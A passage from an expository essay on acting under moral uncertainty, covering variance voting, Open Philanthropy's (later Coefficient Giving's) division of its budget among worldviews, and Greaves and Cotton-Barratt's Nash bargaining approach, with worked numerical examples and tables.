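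The argument needs a common unit to measure gains, but that unit is what it is meant to find. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require that gains be measured on the same scale the person uses to decide, and they prove that only equal variance satisfies this requirement. This makes the argument consistent, but it can't persuade someone who thinks that gains on different theories have no common measure.

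The Saturday case gives an idea of how much depends on these choices. Each rule favours the visit once credence in the promise theory passes a certain threshold:

| Quantity the rule equalises | Promise theory | Welfare theory | Credence in promise theory needed for the visit to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Standard deviation | 0.433 | 0.5 | 46% |
| Average gap between two options | 0.5 | 0.667 | 43% |
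| Average distance from the median | 0.25 | 0.5 | 33% |

All four rules arguably give theories an equal say. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance mainly because it is the only rule that follows from both arguments, though they call their conclusion tentative. One of their collaborators was less satisfied, writing in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search for a principled way to rescale each theory separately had "in a certain sense" failed.

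Equal variance also protects only partly against fanaticism. Dividing by the standard deviation stops a theory from gaining influence by multiplying all its scores by a thousand, but a theory can still concentrate its influence on a few options. Suppose a theory gives one option in every 10,000 a low score and all the others the same higher score. Its standard deviation is about 0.01 of the gap between the two scores, so the gap is about 100 units after rescaling. A theory that divides the options evenly has a gap of 2 units, so against it a credence of about 2% in the first theory is enough to rule out the low-scoring option. If the first theory gave only one option in a hundred million the low score, a credence of 0.02% would be enough. Defenders can reply that this resembles Bostrom's delegates, who give way on most issues to win the few they care about, but the rule still sets no minimum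 credence below which a theory can't control a decision.

### Combining rankings with scores

Most people have some credence in theories that only rank options and some in theories that score them. MacAskill's earlier procedure first averaged the comparable theories, then combined the result with the incomparable ones by variance voting, and finally used the Borda rule to bring in the theories that only rank.

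The book abandons this procedure because losing credence in a theory that favours an option can make that option win. Suppose a person has 4/9 credence in a theory that only ranks the options, in the order A, B, C. She also has 2/9 credence in a theory that scores them 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in a comparable theory that scores them 0, 10 and 20. The first stage averages the two scoring theories into a single ranking of C, B, A, which holds 5/9 of the credence, so C wins. If she loses all her credence in the theory that scores A highest, the ranking theory has 4/7 of the credence and A wins.

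MacAskill and colleagues now suggest a one-step method that gives the Borda scores of theories that only rank options the same variance as the other theories' scores, and averages them all together. A then wins both before and after the change. They endorse the idea only "very tentatively". Tarsney had shown them that a similar reversal returns if the person is also unsure of the facts and rescales each theory after averaging over the factual possibilities. They respond by averaging over factual and moral possibilities together, but this overrides any moral theory that calls for special caution about risk.

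In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney argues that the problem is much wider, because some theories only sort acts into permissible and impermissible, some recognise infinite values, and common-sense morality probably mixes several structures. He tentatively defends combining the theories' assessments in stages as the least bad approach.

### Which options count

The standard deviation depends on the list of options, and in the Saturday case small changes to the list change the winner.

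| Options on the list | Promise theory's standard deviation | Welfare theory's standard deviation | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.433 | 0.5 | visit |
| Staying at home removed | 0.471 | 0.471 | three-way tie |
| Shelter and food bank merged into "volunteer" | 0.471 | 0.471 | visit and volunteering tie |
| Visit split into "by bus" and "by train" | 0.490 | 0.490 | four-way tie |
| Visit split into bus, train and bicycle | 0.5 | 0.471 | shelter and food bank tie |

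Staying at home would not win, but the visit no longer leads if that option is removed. The visit also loses when there are three ways to make it.

Giving each option a size would fix the last three rows. If the visit has size 1/4, then going by bus, train and bicycle share that quarter, and both standard deviations stay as they were. Sizes also allow variance voting to handle many theories with no best or worst option, provided the extreme options have small enough sizes, whereas equal ranges can't handle such theories because they have no range. But someone still has to choose the sizes. If volunteering counted as a single option of size 1/3, alongside the visit and staying at home at 1/3 each, the lead would disappear.

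Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the person's fundamental prior, meaning the probabilities she would give to facing various options before she had any evidence. If the scale depended on her current probabilities instead, it would shift as she learned about the world, and she might knowingly make a choice that she would later regret only because the scale had shifted. With a fixed prior, two people who agree about ethics and the facts may still have to act differently because their priors differ.

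Removing an option, as in the table's second row, is a separate problem, because sizes do not settle which choices the list should cover. A narrow version of the rule calculates each theory's variance from the options in the decision at hand, while a broad version uses all the decisions the person might face. MacAskill and Ord tentatively prefer the narrow version in their book with Bykvist, but prefer the broad one in an article with Cotton-Barratt published the same year.

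The argument for the narrow version is that people can use it. Someone deciding what to do on Saturday knows roughly what her options are, but she has little idea where visiting a friend ranks among everything she might ever do. MacAskill and colleagues accept that, under the narrow version, dropping a losing option can change the winner. They point out that theories can't misreport their rankings, as voters in elections are tempted to do when a voting method has this feature.

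The problem is worst when there are only two options. Rescaling then gives every theory that isn't indifferent the same gap between them, so the narrow version selects the option with more credence behind it, as My Favourite Option does, and ignores the stakes. A person who follows it through a series of paired choices can go round in the kind of circle that Cotton-Barratt described in 2014. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that this leaves her open to exploitation, citing Arif Ahmed's work on cyclic preferences. Gustafsson replies that a very small amount of planning ahead defeats Ahmed's defence.

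Gustafsson's own example of a plan that is worse on every theory works without cycles. A person has 50% credence in each of two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to, say, 60%. She will then choose between a safe option worth 4 on both theories and a risky one worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other. Under the narrow version, she picks the risky option whichever theory the argument favours, because 60% of her credence supports it. Before she hears the argument, though, she can see that this policy is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average on either theory, whereas always choosing the safe option is worth 4.

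The broad version can do better here. If it treats a unit of choiceworthiness as equal on both theories, a loss of 3 at 40% credence outweighs a gain of 1 at 60%, so she chooses the safe option. It also lets a decision about lying matter more on a Kantian theory than on a utilitarian one. But it requires her to know, at least roughly, how choiceworthiness is distributed over every option she might have faced. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not necessarily a method anyone can follow.

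Changing the voting method probably won't stop the result from depending on which options are listed. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the only rescaling methods that respect Pareto improvements and are independent of irrelevant alternatives are those that let one theory dictate. Nash bargaining gives different answers from variance voting, but Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, finds it just as sensitive to how one specifies the full set of options.

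## Charity budgets divided among worldviews, from 2016

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had to divide money among rival moral views while philosophers were working out how moral theories might vote. It mainly advised Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a couple who had promised to give away billions of dollars. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained the approach in *Worldview Diversification* (2016).

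Karnofsky defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. It is broader than a moral theory because it combines views about values, facts and methods. Someone might fund malaria nets instead of campaigns for chickens because she thinks chickens don't matter morally, or because she distrusts any attempt to quantify how much they matter.

His example shows how much can depend on such beliefs. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that its top charity saved one year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at food companies spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gets two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of about 100 hen-years. The campaigns then do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a chicken's life counts as much as a year of a human's, 100 times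 as much if it counts for a hundredth, and no good if chickens don't count. The two uses of money would be about equally good only if the true value of a chicken fell within a narrow range.

Karnofsky points out that if one worldview seems 10,000 times better than the rest, a 1% chance that it is right is enough to make it the best bet, which looks like a reason to back it alone. He also rejects the usual reason for spreading investments, which is to avoid bankruptcy. A philanthropist who achieves nothing suffers no comparable disaster, so Open Philanthropy aimed to maximise expected good without any special aversion to risk.

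### Grounds for splitting the money

Karnofsky favors splitting the money anyway, partly because returns diminish. He guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare, ten times as much money might do only twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good if spent on the best one and 1 unit if spent on any other. Spending everything on the best one does 10 units of good, whereas an equal split does 5 + 9 = 14.

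An equal split isn't the best division either. If ten times the money always does twice the good, the ideal division gives the best worldview about 53% of the budget and each of the others about 5%, for a total of nearly 16 units. These shares depend on how much good each worldview's grants are expected to do, which depends only partly on the funder's credence. If the best worldview were a thousand times as good as the others, the other nine together would get less than a tenth of 1%.

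Karnofsky accepts that diminishing returns can't justify splitting when the gap is that large. His argument depends on his judgement that the plausible worldviews are "in the same ballpark", which he based partly on doubts about the whole method of estimating expected value. Someone who trusts the hen calculation has little reason to accept that judgement.

Karnofsky also argues from fairness. He imagines people with different values making an agreement before any of them knows how much money they will have. They might agree that whoever ends up far richer should fund everyone's most important causes until returns diminish sharply. If the rich person could give up nine tenths of her fortune and still do half the good she could have done by her own standards, everyone has reason to accept the agreement. This argument doesn't require credence in anyone else's values, although a funder still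 has to decide which values to include.

A large funder also has practical reasons to divide its budget. With staff in several fields, it can move quickly if it changes its mind, and it can advise donors who hold different views. Working in many areas also helps it learn, recruit people and show the public what it cares about. Several long shots test its judgement better than one, because the failure of all of them would suggest that something was wrong. These benefits justify keeping a programme of a useful size in each field, but they don't show that a worldview with 30% credence should get 30% of the money.

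The essay gave no formula for the shares. Karnofsky thought the approach made no sense for someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year, because a small donor can't use up a cause's best giving opportunities.

### The 2018 plan

In a January 2018 update, Open Philanthropy proposed dividing its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. It considered three main worldviews. One aimed at good long-term outcomes for civilisation, another at helping people in the near term, and a third at helping both people and animals in the near term.

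The update explained why a single standard was hard to find, a difficulty known as the problem of intertheoretic comparison. Suppose a funder has some credence in a view on which a chicken matters at least 1% as much as a human, and some in a view on which chickens don't matter. If the value of a human life is the fixed unit, a 10% credence in the first view makes a chicken worth at least 0.1% of a human, which would send a great deal of money to animals. If the value of a chicken is the fixed unit, a human is worth at most 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so a 10% credence in the second view is enough to send nearly everything to humans.

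Another difficulty was that some people favour human charities because they distrust speculative estimates. A funder who assigns their doubt a probability and multiplies is already using the method they distrust.

Open Philanthropy called an equal split "blunt and unprincipled" but thought it a useful starting point. Equal shares, like My Favourite Theory, depend on how one counts the views. A choice between near and far future, combined with a choice about animals, gives four worldviews, so equal shares would send half the money to the long term. The update treated the two long-term worldviews as practically one, which would reduce their combined share to a third. Shares based on credence would stay the same.

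One suggestion from Open Philanthropy was to divide the money by credence, funding each worldview in proportion to the probability that one would endorse it after extensive reflection. Open Philanthropy wanted to adjust these shares for the value at stake, practical needs, and deals that imagined representatives of the worldviews might make, including deals about unusually good opportunities. In its example, worldview A has 80% credence and worldview B has 20%, but B's opportunities are 1,000 times as good if B is right. Dividing by credence alone gives B a fifth of the money, while averaging value across the worldviews gives B almost all of it. Open Philanthropy expected to settle somewhere in between but didn't say where.

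| Purpose | Expected allocation in 2018 | Main grounds given |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term outcomes for civilisation | At least 50% of capital | Enormous stakes, unusually good opportunities, neglect by other funders |
| Policy work | At least $50 million a year | Staff, experience and knowledge useful to several worldviews |
| Scientific research | At least $50 million a year | Expert advisers and knowledge useful to several worldviews |
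| "Straightforward charity" | About 10% of capital | Personal ethics, trust, protection against self-deception |
| Animal-inclusive near-term causes | "Significant", with no figure | The animal-inclusive worldview |

None of these figures came from a stated credence. The update's author was still sceptical of the population ethics that most favours long-term giving, and put the chance of coming to accept a strong form of it at "easily over 10%". This is a minimum, so the credence could have been above one half, but the case for the 50% rested mainly on stakes and opportunities.

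The 10% for straightforward charity was based even less on credence. It was meant for giving that clearly helps people in need and doesn't rely on exotic arguments. The author thought that less than 1% would be too little and more than 50% too much, and the organisation's other board members also felt the amount should be significant. For 2017, half of the 10% became a fixed part of each year's giving, and the other half could be spent faster or slower as opportunities allowed. After adjustments, GiveWell's top charities received $75 million. Open Philanthropy's *2018 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* used the same method and arrived at $64 million.

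Staff were to enter their own credences and preferred allocations, possibly in a shared spreadsheet, and discuss their differences. Tuna and Moskovitz would then decide. Open Philanthropy later planned a "worldview investigations" team to examine the debatable views behind its choices.

Kaczmarek and colleagues cite the organisation as a prominent example of giving in "(apparent) accordance" with Proportionality, but call its rationale "somewhat imprecise". The 2018 plan shows that a major funder found credence a natural place to start. Their caution is justified, though, because the adjustments were so large that nobody could work out the credences from the budget.

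### Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It announced that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and would turn its programme areas into funds that other donors could support (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Other donors had provided over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 by the time of the announcement.

Coefficient Giving now explains its approach in *Worldview Diversification*, an undated page based partly on the 2016 essay. The page lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive worldview. Scientific research, which was a practical addition in 2018, is now part of a worldview of its own.

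In 2016, Karnofsky argued mainly that splitting could maximise expected good, and he treated the possibility that worldviews share no common scale as a complication. Coefficient Giving now considers this lack of a common scale the most compelling reason to split. It says it generally allocates money according to how credible or well supported it finds each worldview overall, which is closer to credence weighting than the 2018 plan was. It admits that this will fail to maximise impact by any single standard and that the philosophical position behind it is controversial.

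The page gives no percentages, and Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula. According to GiveWell, Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million in 2026 for opportunities that GiveWell recommends. This can't be compared with the 10% of 2018 without the total for 2026, which now also depends on which funds outside donors choose.

Coefficient Giving compares grants within its global health work by translating outcomes such as economic growth and less lead poisoning into common terms. It splits money between worldviews where it thinks such a translation fails. This makes the policy hard to test by its results. One could count the hens freed from cages and the lives saved, but showing that the split did more good than concentrating the money would require a common scale that Coefficient Giving doubts exists.

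### Criticism and replies

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) criticise one motive for splitting donations, though they don't mention Open Philanthropy. In their example, Mustafa has $1,000 to give and is considering two health charities, each of which he thinks has a 50% chance of doing no net good. He expects slightly more good from one of them, but splitting the money might reduce the chance that his gift does no good from 50% to 25%. They argue that splitting for this reason has more to do with his own record of success than with the state of the world.

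They support this with an example involving a coin toss. If the agent does nothing, the world will be worth 10 after heads and 0 after tails. A safe act adds 10 either way, making the world worth 20 or 10. A risky act adds nothing after heads and slightly more than 20 after tails, making the world worth 10 or slightly more than 20. The risky act gives the world better prospects, but someone averse to risk in her own contribution will choose the safe act if the excess over 20 is small enough.

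The problem grows when several people reason this way. Suppose two donors can each save two lives for certain while causing a small harm, or take a gamble that saves either four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both donors gamble, they are certain to save four lives and cause no harm, but if each avoids risk in their own giving, they save four lives and cause the harm twice.

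The objection has little force against Karnofsky's main case, since he disclaimed this kind of risk aversion and told small donors like Mustafa not to diversify. It matters more for his hope that a varied portfolio would bring Open Philanthropy's actual impact closer to its expected impact. He wanted this mostly so that people could judge the organisation's record, which is a legitimate aim, but a funder could easily give up too much for it. The argument also depends on an agreed measure of how good the world is, so it doesn't settle what to do when worldviews share no such measure.

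Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that fixed shares leave Pareto improvements unused. For an invented example, suppose a health bucket and an animal bucket each get $1 million a year. A million dollars does 3 units of good for health this year and 1 next year, but 1 unit for animals this year and 3 next year. Each bucket achieves 4 units over the two years. If health spends all the money this year and animals get all of it next year, each achieves 6, assuming that larger grants do as much good per dollar. The animal bucket could save its own money for next year without a deal, but the health bucket would have to borrow.

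Sempere considers letting the worldviews trade, but objects that the result would depend on arbitrary things such as each side's negotiating skill or stubbornness. He suspects that a funder would often do better to decide directly how much she values outcomes in different areas and then aim for the greatest total value.

Defenders of splitting reply that a person can hold several sets of values with no exchange rate between them. This reasonably answers the demand for a single rate, but it doesn't justify spending that is wasteful by every worldview's standards. The 2018 plan avoided part of the problem by allowing money in a bucket to be saved and by proposing deals between buckets.

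That plan also mentioned ways to settle such deals that didn't depend on how stubborn each party was, including a form of variance voting and minimax relative concession, which minimizes the largest sacrifice any party makes as a fraction of what it could have gained. Open Philanthropy also considered compensating for other people's giving. If two worldviews seemed equally appealing but 99% of the world's philanthropy already followed one of them, the other might deserve far more than half of Open Philanthropy's budget. Open Philanthropy felt "quite unsettled" about how to identify fair deals and did not choose among these methods.

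## Moral theories as bargainers: the Nash solution, 2019 to 2024

Open Philanthropy wanted deals between worldviews that did not depend on how stubborn each side was. Economists have a standard formula for such deals, the Nash bargaining solution, which Cotton-Barratt had tried on a toy case in 2014. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019) turned it into a general rule for acting under moral uncertainty, keeping the bargaining from Bostrom's parliament but not the voting.

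### The model

The players are the moral theories in which a person has some credence, and pᵢ is her credence in theory Tᵢ. The set A contains her options, and uᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a on theory Tᵢ. The disagreement point d is the outcome assumed to follow if the players fail to agree, and dᵢ is its choiceworthiness on Tᵢ. The rule sets aside every option that is worse than the disagreement point on any theory. Among the rest, it picks the option with the largest value of

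N(a) = (u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

Each bracket is the gain from option a on one theory, and the exponents give more weight to gains on theories with more credence. With credences of 0.75 and 0.25, a 1% larger gain on the first theory raises the product about as much as a 3% larger gain on the second.

The set of options must be bounded, so that no theory's scores are unlimited. It must also be convex, meaning that any lottery between two options is also an option. A lottery's score on a theory is the average of the scores of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The scores therefore have to reflect how the theory ranks lotteries. If a theory ranks B equal to a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B's score must be 70% of the way from C's to A's. This excludes theories that rank options in a circle and theories that judge a lottery only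 by its worst possible result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt did not know how to include such theories, and they note that MEC has the same problem.

The person never has to decide how many broken promises equal one death. Multiplying all of T₁'s scores by 1,000 multiplies every option's product by 1,000^p₁, so the same option wins. Adding a constant to T₁'s scores raises u₁(a) and d₁ equally, so the gain does not change.

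How Kira counts theories does not matter either. Suppose an option brings a gain of g on Human Welfare, in which she has 40% credence. If she splits that view into two identical versions at 20% each, they contribute g^0.2 × g^0.2 = g^0.4, the same as the unsplit view. The same split reversed the verdict of My Favourite Theory.

John Nash derived the equal-weight version of this formula in 1950 from a few axioms about reasonable agreements. Later economists showed that players who take turns making offers would reach the same result. Another solution, Kalai–Smorodinsky, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. With two parties, it matches the minimax relative concession that Open Philanthropy had mentioned. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examined only the Nash solution. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which concerns bargaining between separate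 agents, also argues for choosing a bargaining solution explicitly rather than adding up rescaled scores. It suggests the Nash solution because the parties might converge on it without talking. This reason is weaker for one person weighing moral theories, since she has nobody to coordinate with.

### What happens if the theories fail to agree

When a union and an employer bargain, the disagreement point might be a strike, and one can estimate how costly it would be to each side. Moral theories can't go on strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that the bargaining is a metaphor and that no fact settles what would happen without an agreement. One simply has to choose a disagreement point that makes the rule give acceptable answers. They list three kinds:

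- the "anti-utopia point", which combines the worst available score on each theory, even if no single option is that bad on all of them;
- the "random dictator" point, a lottery that picks each theory's favourite option with a probability equal to the credence in that theory;
- an outside default, such as doing nothing or doing whatever the person would prefer on non-moral grounds.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which compares ways of reaching a compromise between several parties, treats setting a default as a minor problem, because scoring a default is much like scoring any other action. That is fair when everyone knows what the default is, but under moral uncertainty the difficulty is choosing which action to score as the default.

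An example from Greaves's slides shows how much that choice matters. Someone is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable to refraining, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. The scores below are invented and include the option of having no dinner. On the permissive theory, going hungry is 20 times as great a loss as eating a vegetarian meal. On the strict theory, going hungry is a twentieth as bad as eating meat.

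| | Permissive theory (90%) | Strict theory (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | 1 | 0 |
| Vegetarian dinner | 0 | 1 |
| No dinner | −19 | 0.95 |

Nobody would choose to have no dinner, since the vegetarian meal is better on both theories. The real choice is therefore between the two meals, or a lottery between them. If x is the probability of eating meat, the gains are x − d₁ and (1 − x) − d₂. Their sum is always 1 − d₁ − d₂, and the product is largest when this sum is divided in proportion to credence. Hence

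x = d₁ + p₁ × (1 − d₁ − d₂)

If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the rule picks the nearer end.

| Disagreement point | Its scores | Probability of eating meat |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the two meals on each theory | (0, 0) | 90% |
| Worst of all three options on each theory | (−19, 0) | 0% |
| Random dictator | (0.9, 0.1) | 90% |
| No dinner | (−19, 0.95) | 0% |
| Meat, because the person likes the taste | (1, 0) | 100% |

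The person's credences and her views about the meals are the same in every row. Only the assumption about what would happen without a deal changes.

The two 90% rows illustrate a general result. With two options and either of those disagreement points, the rule always recommends a lottery weighted by credence, however slight the pleasure of meat and however grave the wrong of eating it. Greaves notes that MEC would probably recommend that this person not eat meat. The rule gives that answer only when the default includes hunger, because comparison with hunger shows how small the difference between the meals is on the permissive theory.

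Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish two senses of "high stakes". In the first, a choice matters more on one theory than on another, a comparison that requires a common unit. In the second, a choice matters more on a theory than most choices do on that same theory. The Nash rule can be sensitive only to the second, and only when there are more than two options or the default is informative.

### Three options and a compromise

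Adding a good compromise makes the Nash solution more decisive. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, two theories score three options as (1, 0) for A, (0.7, 0.7) for B and (0, 1) for C. The disagreement point is (0, 0), the worst score on each theory. B's product is 0.7^p₁ × 0.7^p₂, which equals 0.7 for any credences p₁ and p₂ because they add up to 1.

B beats every other option and every lottery when p₁ is between 0.3 and 0.7. Each percentage point of probability moved from B to A adds 0.003 to the gain on T₁ and takes 0.007 from the gain on T₂. Since both gains start at 0.7, this raises the product only if 0.3 × p₁ is greater than 0.7 × p₂, which requires p₁ to be above 0.7. By symmetry, moving probability from B to C raises the product only if p₁ is below 0.3.

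MEC would select B over the same range if it took these scores at face value, since A then averages p₁, C averages p₂ and B averages 0.7. Variance voting agrees, because the two theories' scores are equally spread out. The methods differ outside that range. At a credence of 0.8 in T₁, MEC selects A, whereas the Nash rule recommends A with a probability of one third and B otherwise. Under the Nash rule, the probability of A then rises steadily with credence in T₁ and reaches 1 only when the person is certain of T₁.

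B's advantage also depends on the disagreement point. If the random dictator replaces the worst scores as that point, the rule recommends B outright only for credences between about 0.44 and 0.56. The random dictator lottery already gives a theory with 70% credence an expected score of 0.7 on its own scale, which is as much as B offers, so B is no better than the lottery on that theory.

### Aversion to moral risk

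The option with the largest product is also the one with the largest logarithm of the product, which is

p₁ × log(u₁(a) − d₁) + p₂ × log(u₂(a) − d₂) + …

This is the expected value of the logarithm of the gain, with credences as the probabilities. A logarithm rises by the same amount each time its argument doubles, so raising the gain from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising it from 10 to 20. The rule therefore favours an option with moderate gains on every theory over one with a large gain on some and a small gain on others. Economists call this risk aversion, and here the risk concerns which moral theory is true.

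Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with two acts, two equally probable theories and two equally probable states of the world. Each cell gives the scores on T₁ and T₂.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act a | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Act b | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

If the theories share a unit, both acts have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5, so MEC ranks them equally. Act a has an expected score of 1.5 on each theory, while act b scores 2 on T₁ and 1 on T₂. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash product is √1.5 × √1.5 = 1.5 for act a and √2 × √1 ≈ 1.41 for act b, so the Nash solution ranks act a higher. The 2019 draft gives the products as about 0.58 and 0.5, but these are their base-2 logarithms. The ranking is the same.

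The Nash rule averages over states within each theory before taking the logarithm, so it is averse to risk between theories but indifferent to risk between states. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with James, who has a fixed budget to divide between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare. One does far more good per pound, but he is unsure which because he does not know how much animals matter. If the good done is proportional to the money spent, as they assume, then under MEC James should give everything to one cause, or be indifferent if the two have equal expected value. Under the Nash rule, with the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, he should split the money in proportion to his credences.

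The Nash solution rates splitting a budget and tossing a weighted coin to decide where all of it goes as equally good, so it gives only limited support to the common intuition that Jane should divide her fortune between deworming and soup kitchens. If James has 70% credence in the theory that favours poverty relief, a 70:30 split scores 0.7 and 0.3 of the maximum on the two theories. A coin toss with a 70% chance of sending everything to poverty relief has the same expected scores. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin toss.

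Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reject the defence of the coin that if thousands of donors each tossed one, the total would be divided in nearly the same proportions. They say this confuses one person's uncertainty with a problem of coordinating many people. In her slides, Greaves adds that people also like to hedge when they are unsure only of the facts, which the Nash rule does not support. Together these points make the rule a poor explanation of why people split.

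The tie between splitting and tossing a coin disappears if returns diminish. If both of James's causes had returns that diminish as steeply as Karnofsky guessed, half the budget would do about 81% as much good as all of it, whereas a fair coin gives each cause only half its maximum on average. Both MEC and the Nash rule can then recommend splitting. The Nash shares equal the credences if returns fall off equally fast in both causes, but not otherwise. If Jane has 70% credence in a theory that favors a cause with constant returns, and 30% in one that favors a cause with Karnofsky's steep decline, the rule gives the first cause about 89% of the money.

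The preference for lotteries also breaks Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory which implies that a lottery between two equally good options is no better than either. With equal credences and the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, giving everything to poverty relief and giving everything to animals each have a Nash product of zero, while a fair coin toss between them has a product of 0.5. No version of MEC can rank the options this way, so the Nash rule is not MEC with a particular choice of units. Cotton-Barratt had reached that conclusion in 2014 from a single example. He and Greaves do not count the violation as an objection in itself, because any real rival to MEC must break one of the axioms.

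The Nash solution has a further problem when a theory's gain is zero. Suppose someone has 1% credence in a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. The gain on that theory is always zero, so the product is zero for every option, and all the options that are no worse than the disagreement point tie. Greaves calls this result "bad" in her slides and leaves it as an open problem. Leaving the indifferent theory out of the product would avoid this, but a theory on which some outcomes are a trillionth better than others would still get its full 1% weight, because the size of the units makes no difference. Variance voting has the same oddity.

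### When a theory with little credence wins

Multiplying all of a theory's scores by the same positive number doesn't change the Nash solution, so a theory can't dominate merely because it assigns enormous importance to everything it covers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate fanaticism with Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, roughly a billion for every human, so MEC can lead her to spend nearly all her time and money on them. If the good done is proportional to the money spent, and the disagreement point is spending nothing, the Nash rule gives a theory with 1% credence 1% of her budget, however many insects there are.

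*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) treats the control that a few low-credence theories can have under MEC as a reason to look for other rules. The Nash rule is only a partial answer, because a theory with little credence can still win. Suppose that T₁, which has most of the credence, favours a₁ and that T₂ favours a₂. The rule recommends a₂ outright if

p₂ / p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − d₁)] × [(u₂(a₂) − d₂) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))]

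The first fraction compares the loss on T₁ from choosing a₂ with the gain on T₁ from a₂ over the disagreement point. It is small when the disagreement point is so bad on T₁ that even a₂, the option T₁ ranks lower, is a large improvement. The second fraction is small when, on T₂, a₂ is far better than a₁ but barely better than the disagreement point. When both fractions are small, T₁ has much to gain from a deal and T₂ has little.

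The dinner example meets this condition easily. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst option of the three, the right-hand side is 1/19, and the strict theory wins whenever its credence is above 5%. If the disagreement point is having no dinner, the right-hand side is 1/380, and a credence of about 0.3% is enough. Many people would approve of that result, because the pleasure at stake is small and the possible wrong is grave. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt likewise do not claim that resisting such theories is always a merit. They cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any rule that avoids fanaticism must be "timid", meaning that it refuses to accept a tiny reduction in the chance of success for an arbitrarily large increase in the prize.

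The disagreement point can also give a theory something close to a veto, because the rule excludes any option that is worse than the disagreement point on any theory, however low the credence in that theory. In the dinner example, a lottery with more than a 5% chance of meat is worse on the strict theory than having no dinner. If having no dinner is the disagreement point, the rule therefore never allows the person more than a 5% chance of eating meat, even if her credence in the strict theory is one in a trillion.

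Newberry and Ord discuss a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person. If the default is staying at home, any drive that kills insects is worse than the default on that theory, so the Nash rule forbids the drive if the theory has any credence above zero. MEC would permit the drive if the credence were low enough, so the Nash rule is more fanatical in this case.

The random dictator avoids that veto but has a different weakness. Suppose that someone has 99% credence in T₁ and 1% in T₂, with these invented scores:

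| | T₁ (99%) | T₂ (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary option | 1 | 0 |
| Concession | 0 | 0.9 |
| Catastrophe | −10,000 | 1 |

The disagreement point includes a 1% chance of the catastrophe, so its score on T₁ is 0.99 − 100, or about −99. The rule recommends the concession outright. If the catastrophe scored only −10 on T₁, it would give the concession a probability of about 1%. A theory thus gains influence when its favourite option is very bad by the other theories' standards. Yudkowsky had worried that delegates might issue threats, and this disagreement point has the effect of a threat without any delegate making one.

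### Options that nobody would choose

Variance voting can give different verdicts when the list of options changes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt test whether bargaining does better by applying both methods to the example of Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and receives four applications. He is unsure whether only human beings have moral status or all sentient creatures do.

| Application | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
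|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease that mostly affects humans | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are no better than any other application on either theory, and on one theory they are far worse. It seems clear that Abdullah should choose among the other three as if nobody had proposed the experiments.

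With equal credences, variance voting fails this test. Including the experiments changes the winner from the disease project to the cash transfers. It raises the standard deviation of the first column from about 4 to 28 and leaves the second almost unchanged, so the differences between the other projects count for much less on the theory that includes animals.

The Nash rule also switches from the disease project to the cash transfers when the experiments are added, if the disagreement point is each theory's worst score among all the applications. Without the experiments, that point is (10, 0), and the disease project has a product of √5 × √9 ≈ 6.7, while the other two have products of zero. With the experiments, the point is (−50, 0), and the cash transfers have a product of √60 × √10 ≈ 24.5, compared with √65 × √9 ≈ 24.2 for the disease project.

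Both methods can be fixed by ignoring dominated options when setting the scale or the disagreement point. An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. The disease project then wins with or without the experiments. The random dictator never needs this fix, since a dominated option is no theory's favourite. Under the random dictator, Abdullah would hold a lottery with a 7/9 chance of the disease project and a 2/9 chance of the leaflets.

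Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the two approaches do about equally well on this test. The Nash rule would do better with an outside default, because removing any losing option would then leave the result unchanged. One of Nash's axioms guarantees this as long as the disagreement point doesn't change. But an outside default also produces the near-vetoes in the dinner and driving examples.

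### From "inferior" to an open question

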